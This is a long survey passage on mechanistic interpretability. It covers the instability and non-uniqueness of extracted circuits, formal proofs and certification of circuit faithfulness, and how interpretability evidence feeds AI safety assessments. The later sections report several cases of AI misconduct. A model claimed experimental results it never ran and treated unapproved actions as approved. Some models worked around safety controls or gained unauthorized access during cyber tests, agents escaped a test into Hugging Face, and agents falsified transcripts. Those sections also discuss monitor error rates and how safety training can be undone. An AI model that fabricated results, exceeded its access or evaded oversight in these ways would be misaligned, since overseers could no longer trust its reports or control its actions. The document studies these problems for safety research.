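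The circuit found also depends on the settings. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers tried seven combinations of method, averaging and ablation. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer one over another. But one of the six had 10 connections and shared only about three of them with the most typical circuit, which had 28.

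The IOI circuits in the same model also varied, but they had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about circuits that match the model's behavior.

Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that overlap figures can also mislead. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each had an average overlap of 0.666, which suggests that the two models work in much the same way.

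However, many heads had tied scores, and the analysis broke ties by the heads' order in its list. That order was the same for both models, so the analysis kept picking the same heads whether or not the models used them alike. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance.

High overlap can also be close to what chance would produce. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a single model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. But in the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but that threshold means little without a random baseline.

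Sheng and Fu got a clearer result from a direct intervention. From the sparse model, they removed the components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. This supports a claim about what a group of components does, which is more useful than a claim that two lists of heads are similar.

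### Many explanations for one network

More data would reduce instability caused by noise, but it would not help if several incompatible explanations fit the same model equally well. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps.

In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

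They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Passing an intervention test perfectly was therefore not enough to single out an explanation.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were left unused. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

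These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since two circuits may differ only by a neuron that does nothing important. The networks are also tiny, and language models learn far more complicated tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not extend to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it doesn't should explain why it would disappear.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

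One answer is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions from different basic quantities. By this standard, an analyst can accept any explanation that predicts what a model will do and shows how to change it.

The IOI circuit passes a modest test of this kind. The circuit suggests that GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object partly by detecting which name has occurred twice, so repeating both names should make the model choose the wrong one more often. When the researchers tried this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

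An explanation can also sound informative without improving anyone's predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study didn't cover circuits, but the same comparison would be a good test of whether a circuit is useful.

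Usefulness on tested cases is a weaker standard for explanations in safety than in physics. The two formulations of mechanics agree in every case, but two circuits that agree on a few hundred prompts may imply different behavior on an untested prompt or after further training.

### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

Another possibility is that different circuits are partial views of the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. The model reads a series of random words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and has to supply the next word in the series. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a control mixture. They ran ACDC on three independent datasets for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

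At first, the circuits seemed to be specialized. Those from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But several results suggest that the specialization was not real:

- In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same band. Across the five models, the circuits nevertheless kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy, on average, when tested on the other datasets from their band.
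- In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions gave nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to less than 0.5%, so none of them had missed an independent route that could do the task alone.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The method detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

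As with zero ablation, the circuits looked better when the researchers ablated whole components instead of single connections. In the largest model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%, so a very incomplete circuit looked nearly perfect.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share a mechanism without comparing their connections or describing the algorithm. They alter parts of one model outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. They then check whether the model's internal representations resemble the second model's as closely as they resemble those of its own altered copies. This gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by their representations.

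They tried this on 600 small models that used six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between those and the two that count duplicates. On IOI, the averages were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the IOI test relies on published circuits to decide which parts are safe to alter, so an incomplete circuit could distort the result.

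There is therefore good evidence that copying in these Pythia models uses a single mechanism, and a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement suggested the same for that task. The evidence doesn't extend to every task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites another study of IOI in which different sentence templates led to systematically different circuits. Refusing harmful requests could plausibly involve several mechanisms too, since the requests vary much more than IOI sentences.

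An analyst can test this by extracting several circuits from each kind of prompt and running every circuit on every kind. If the circuits work on one another's prompts, the connections they share are the best candidates for the mechanism. If they don't, an analyst may learn little about how the model refuses requests about weapons from a circuit for refusing requests about malware, even if that circuit is highly faithful on malware prompts.

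## Can the error of an explanation be bounded by proof?

Testing a circuit reveals a failure only if someone runs a prompt that triggers it. A proof can cover every input in a chosen set, including untested ones. Researchers have proved several such guarantees since 2024, but only for very small networks or narrow claims.

### A guarantee compared with an average

Suppose an analyst runs a circuit on 1,000 random prompts and it agrees with the model on all of them. The analyst can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of prompts drawn in the same way. This doesn't settle what happens on any particular prompt, or on prompts drawn in another way, such as those that an attacker writes. A worst-case guarantee has a different form:

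for every input x in the set S, |circuit(x) − model(x)| ≤ δ

No attacker can find an exception inside S. The guarantee is more useful the more S contains and the smaller δ is. If δ is larger than the model's margin between its top two answers, the circuit could give either answer without violating the guarantee. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it rules nothing out, as when a proof shows only that a model's accuracy is at least 0%.

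### Why bounds loosen from layer to layer

The usual way to bound an error in a deep network is to work through it one layer at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this rule:

bound after a layer ≤ K × bound before the layer + new error in the layer

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 3 in every layer, and an explanation adds a new error of at most 0.01 in each:

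| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 3.64 | 2,657 |

If the model prefers the right answer by a margin of 2, and the bound applies to that margin, the bound is too large to be useful from the sixth layer on. The real error may be much smaller. If layers neither magnify nor shrink a typical error, and the new errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 0.01 × √12, or 0.035, after 12 layers. An analyst who tested the explanation would measure an error close to that. Proving that the error always stays this small would require showing that no input makes the errors line up.

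Bounds also loosen when a method discards the relationships between quantities. If one component writes x and another writes −x, their sum is always 0. But if x ranges from −1 to 1 and the method tracks each component's range separately, it can only bound the sum between −2 and 2.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with attention. Suppose a head's weights on three tokens lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But attention weights must add up to 1, and the only values in these ranges that do are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first token always gets the most attention.

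### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a model into proofs about its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, no MLP layer, no normalization and about 8,300 parameters. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

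The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so the softmax puts most of the attention on the largest number. The head then copies what it attends to.

A proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound can never exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences is a valid proof, but a very long one that requires no understanding. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

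| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers to group cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the model's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second strategy works because a one-layer attention-only model that is right on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers must also be right on the full sequence. It takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every possible sequence, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs gave a useful bound only when they used the whole explanation of the mechanism, and even then they guaranteed much lower accuracy.

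Part of the loss came from ignoring how terms were related. A simpler version of the third strategy minimized two terms separately, although both depended on the same number in the sequence, so the two minimums could use different values for that number. This version guaranteed only 34.9%. A correction that kept most of the shared variation together doubled the guarantee for about the same computation.

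Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", the opposite of optimal ablation, because whoever writes the proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful value possible. A more faithful explanation leaves out less, so it should give a tighter bound. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were indeed tighter for models that fit the explanation more closely.

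This worst-case assumption also blocked shorter proofs. The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. A single direction, corresponding to the size of the number, describes that product very well and is about 620 times as strong as the next direction. But computing the full product requires much of the computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. When the researchers simplified each matrix before multiplying, every matrix left a small error. The worst combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the bound became vacuous.

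The researchers call this leftover "structureless noise". They could see that the errors didn't compound in practice, but had no short explanation of why. They suspect that often none exists, and suggest that future researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases. A short proof therefore has to describe the main mechanism correctly and also explain why the rest of the network doesn't interfere with it.

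### Using a proof to test an explanation

A failed proof can reveal a gap that other tests miss. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 small networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues developed a more complete explanation. Proofs based on it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as checking every input.

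For about half of the networks, the same program gave no guarantee. The researchers found that many of these networks didn't work as the explanation claimed. They also turned one of the older explanations into a proof, which gave a bound of 0% for every network. Intervention experiments had not exposed this explanation's weakness, and they gave similar results even on a network for which the researchers knew it was wrong.

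A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they converted the older account into a proof, and that the account contained real insights. A tight bound is much more informative, since it can't arise by luck.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP layer in a model that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an approximation, so the researchers could bound the layer's error without running all 3,481 inputs. The model had only one layer, and its attention was fixed in advance.

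In all three studies, people had to work out the proof strategy for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for a whole model, even a 33-million-parameter one that writes children's stories.

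The error comes partly from treating each neuron as though a single feature controlled it. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total input. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%. An analyst can therefore make a model's description easier to prove things about, but the description becomes somewhat less accurate.

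### Circuits that a verifier has checked

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the difference between a circuit and the full model instead of the model's accuracy. They use neural network verifiers, programs that determine whether any input in a given region can produce a forbidden output. To apply one, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network, and forbid any difference between their outputs larger than a tolerance δ. They define two guarantees:

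- **Input robustness:** for every input within a small distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's. The components outside the circuit keep fixed values, such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** on each chosen example, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's whichever values replace the other components, provided the model could produce those values on some input in a stated region.

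The second guarantee addresses the sensitivity to replacement values that affects ordinary ablation, because it covers a whole range of values at once.

The search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier confirms that the guarantee still holds. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but tested each removal only on sampled inputs. They then checked how many of the resulting circuits satisfied the input guarantee:

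| Image task | Sampled circuits that satisfied the guarantee | Time per sampled circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits satisfy the guarantee by construction, so the low rates for sampled circuits are the main finding. On every task, more than half of the circuits that passed ordinary tests could fail after a tiny change to an image. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. For patching robustness, 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation satisfied the guarantee. Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes.

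Hadad and colleagues also show why a circuit can contain unnecessary parts even if removing any one of them breaks it. Suppose three components output a, b and b, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of b cancel, so the result is a. Removing one copy of b gives the wrong answer, but removing both still gives a. The researchers proved that their search avoids this problem under certain conditions, mainly that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

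The networks in these experiments are small image classifiers from a verification competition, and the guarantee covers only small changes to the chosen images. Within that range, the circuit's outputs are provably close to the model's, but a different set of components might match the model's outputs equally well.

### Certifying attention in GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied related methods to language models to certify where an attention head attends. They tested the two duplicate token heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that belong to the published indirect object identification circuit, using 60 prompts. When every number in the token embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, they could certify that one head's main attention target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. With changes of up to 0.002, they could not certify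 either head on any prompt.

Even on the unaltered prompts, the second head behaved as expected in only 36 of 60 cases, while the first did in all 60. A failure to certify also doesn't prove that a head's attention shifts, because the bound may be too loose. In the second layer of GPT-2 Small, the method certified 48% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 78%. The gap was wider in GPT-2 Medium, at 41% and 91%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

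Only the first-layer results are fully proven. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but as with the estimated bound for attribution patching, sampling can't guarantee that the bound holds.

A further difficulty with text is that a word like "Mary", unlike an image, can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to produce another valid input. The researchers found in their calibration that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other prompt that a user could type.

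### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different problem, the tendency of a circuit to change when the analyst changes the prompts used to find it. They adapt randomized smoothing, a method that gets a stable answer by combining many runs on randomly altered data:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability p.
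2. Run any circuit-finding method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Include a component if its share of the runs is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if its absence is equally consistent, and otherwise leave it undecided. Undecided components stay out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The reasoning is fairly simple. An edited example can't affect a run that deletes it, and a run deletes all r edited examples with probability pʳ. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. The majority stays the same as long as

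τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit can lower a 95% share to no less than 55%, so the component keeps its majority. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so r is 1. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the votes come from a sample of possible deletions. It covers only the majority vote, so an analyst who repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset might find that a component's share had fallen below 95%, which would leave it undecided.

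Anani and colleagues certified circuits in image classifiers against one edit to a set of 50 images, and circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 Small against 8 to 59 edits. Certifying against the most edits required deleting 99% of the prompts in each run of the circuit-finding method. On ordinary test prompts, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of uncertified ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. Reusing calculations between runs kept the added computation to about 2.4 times the time of a single run for an image classifier.

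### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

A method that always returned the same ten attention heads, whatever the data, would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. More realistic methods can also make the same mistake every time. Attribution patching underestimated one important head in the indirect object identification task overall. If it did so on nearly every subset of prompts, smoothing would certify that the head doesn't belong in the circuit.

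Smoothing can also remove real parts of a mechanism. Suppose a model relies on one head for only 2% of harmful requests. Most random subsets would give that head little weight, so the procedure would exclude it or leave it undecided. The resulting circuit would be smaller and more stable but omit a head that matters on rare inputs.

The accuracy figures for images don't resolve this. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%. A circuit that does so much better than its model isn't reproducing what the model does. The test also used only images from the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues themselves warn that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of a model's behavior.

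### How far the methods have reached

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, took another approach to a larger model by rebuilding it to make proof easier. He started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small that used simpler nonlinear functions. He removed its normalization and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. He then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set.

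Running the circuit on every prompt would also have established that. The proof also shows that the choice stays the same even if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. Both results apply to the rebuilt model, not the original. On a very similar task with brackets, the only circuit that gave exact results kept all 144 attention heads.

| Work | Largest network | What the guarantee covers |
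|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One attention layer, about 8,300 parameters | Accuracy on all 16.8 million inputs |
| Yip and colleagues | One layer with 512 MLP neurons | The MLP layer's error on all 3,481 inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Circuit outputs near the chosen images |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium, 355 million parameters (partly estimated) | Attention under tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings |
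| Somani | A rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 Small | One two-way choice on 1,280 prompts |
| Anani and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | Which components the circuit includes, under up to 59 data edits |

The guarantees get weaker as the networks get larger. Guarantees that cover every possible input exist only for networks with a single layer and at most about 17 million possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so nobody could check them all, and deployed models accept much longer prompts. Deployed models also have many more layers than the networks in the table, and each layer can make the bounds larger.

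Faster verifiers would help with size, but a proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. Gross and colleagues point out that their approach works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. "Outputs the largest number" has such a specification, but nobody has written one for "does not deceive the user" that a program could check against a model's weights.

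## Have such errors led to wrong safety conclusions?

Developers who look inside their models to judge safety rely on approximate tools, because no proof yet covers a deployed model. Researchers have documented several cases in which a simplified analysis gave a wrong or incomplete account of something that matters for safety. Nobody has publicly shown that such an error led a developer to release a model it should have held back, partly because internal analysis has mostly supplemented other evidence and partly because outsiders would find such a case very hard to detect.

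### Internal analysis in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 report describing the model's safety tests, contained an early example of using analysis of a model's internals in a pre-release audit. The analysis examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use.

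Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented a situation as fake or as a test. When they suppressed those directions, some misaligned behavior became more common. They also suppressed random directions as a control. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called this work an influential case study.

In April 2026, Anthropic also monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Anthropic used gradients to find which features affected the model's behavior, so it could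 have missed important ones, as attribution patching does.

Anthropic's more recent cards use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

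The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Suppose the first model always wrote "Paris" for an activation that represents Rome, and the second learned to turn "Paris" back into that activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Starting both models as copies of one that already uses words normally makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

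Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They also checked the case studies from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and varied prompts. On an automated benchmark, agents with NLAs did better than the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These results are good evidence that the tool produces useful leads, but not that any particular description is correct.

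### What the disclosed controls can catch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes the procedure. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts using an NLA and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns of behavior, and people reviewed them. Each decoded state was rated on a five-point scale for how informative it was about the model's motives.

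In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tools for running code. The NLA described the passage as an account of an experiment that never took place. The transcript shows that the result was made up, but the claim that the model represented it as made up depends on the NLA.

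The investigator also found cases where the model left out a caveat it seemed to consider important, or treated an action as approved when the user had not approved it. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment, and noted that they were consistent with earlier models.

That judgment rests on a limited search. Behavioral monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so the analysis could explain suspicious behavior but was unlikely to find a hidden problem behind behavior that looked normal. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, while most of the card's other tests used the final one. Anthropic disclosed both facts but did not estimate how often the NLA's readings were wrong or how often it missed something.

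Error rates matter more once a card turns readings into statistics. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The true share depends on two unknown rates:

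reported share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

With a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a reported 43% would mean a true share of 47%. If the false alarm rate were also 20%, the true share would be 38%. The increase from one model to the next would still be real if the error rates stayed the same. But an NLA starts from a copy of the model it describes, so its accuracy may change with each new model.

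The main complaint in cheema's essay is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. A reading can show that a model treats a situation as a test, but to learn what the model would otherwise have done, an analyst has to intervene, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

### The role of internal evidence in the overall argument

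An error in an NLA's readings would not necessarily overturn Anthropic's conclusion about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the models' particular training, and the alignment assessment. Internal analysis contributes to the last. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes it under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on whether behavioral tests might have misled the testers.

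The four reasons are not fully independent. If an NLA missed a kind of evaluation awareness in one model after another, both the record of earlier models and the latest assessment would look better than they should. The same report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Developers may come to depend more on evidence from inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

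Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same week, similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many new monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

A monitor needs low error rates because serious misconduct is rare. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the true rate were 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 real cases. A monitor that caught 90% of them and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of the other completions would produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Such a monitor could still be useful if another system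 or a person checked its alarms.

### Incident investigations

Anthropic also uses internal analysis to find out why a model misbehaved. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in tests by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. It blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

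These incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in September 2026, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. But Anthropic has not published anything that attributes the earlier rating to a faulty internal analysis. It says its earlier system cards had already described both alignment problems. The testers apparently misjudged how much these problems would matter in practice.

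Another major incident of 2026 involved no published analysis of the model's internals. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the long reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organization METR and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and could not run the main model involved. As far as those reports show, nobody had examined the model's internals, so an approximation could not have misled the investigators.

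The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications. Internal readings may be harder for a model to manipulate, as Henry argues, but researchers have found that they can be wrong even without manipulation.

### Toxic neurons and preference training

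Developers often use preference training to make a model less harmful. One form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what changes in GPT-2 Medium when DPO trains it to avoid toxic language.

They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognize toxic comments, and used its weights as a "toxic direction" in the residual stream. They then picked out the MLP neurons whose output weights pointed most closely in that direction and found that many of them promoted curses and insults. After DPO, the neurons' output weights had barely changed, but the neurons were less active on prompts that had previously led to toxic text.

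Lee and colleagues inferred that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and teaches the model to avoid activating them. They also made the trained model toxic again by strengthening the input weights of a few of those neurons. This suggested one reason safety training is so easy to undo.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, asked whether the quieter toxic neurons could account for the whole improvement. They ablated the most toxic neurons and used activation patching, and neither test reproduced the full effect of DPO. They then added up the changes over all neurons, using

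contribution of a neuron = change in its activation × (its output weights · toxic direction)

The toxic neurons supplied only 31.8% of the reduction. The rest came from many other neurons, including some that write against the toxic direction and had become more active. Changes in still other neurons made the model slightly more toxic. A later version of the study covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and put the toxic neurons' share at 2.5% to 24%.

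The original analysis used a short list of strong neurons to represent the change in every MLP layer. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, so if the projection onto the toxic direction falls by 10 units and the toxic neurons account for 3.2 of them, the other neurons need to contribute only about 0.00007 each on average. Inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal changes that small.

The revised shares are also approximations, because they represent toxicity as a single linear direction and measure what each neuron writes but not how later layers respond. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding that ablation and patching did not reproduce DPO's effect.

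The error affected the mechanistic claim, but the broader safety conclusion mostly held. DPO still seems to suppress toxic language without removing the model's ability to produce it. The mistake would matter to a developer who monitored or deleted only the toxic neurons and expected the same protection as DPO provides. There is no public record of a developer doing so.

### Where to edit a fact

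A developer might want to remove a dangerous piece of knowledge by changing the weights that store it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method for finding such weights. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave that answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought "Seattle" back.

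Restoring middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers hold facts, and built ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one such layer.

If the conclusion were a good guide to editing, edits would work best where tracing shows the strongest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, mainly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

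The tracing results gave essentially no guidance on which layers to edit. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing showed little effect, and were not necessarily more successful where it showed a large one. The layer's position in the network predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and four other versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and amplifying one. Tracing was informative in only one version, and even there the layer's position was a much better predictor.

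This can happen partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 5 to 8 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 15 that adds 6 to the logit of "Paris" makes the model answer "Paris", even though layer 15 never held the original fact. Finding where restoring an activation is sufficient to bring back an answer therefore doesn't show where an edit can override it.

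The tracing experiments contain simplifications. Noise can put the model in an unnatural state, and Meng and colleagues restored several neighboring MLP layers together, which makes the location less precise. But the mismatch between tracing and editing results could remain even if every tracing measurement were exact. The main fault was using tracing results to decide where to edit, which is a different causal question.

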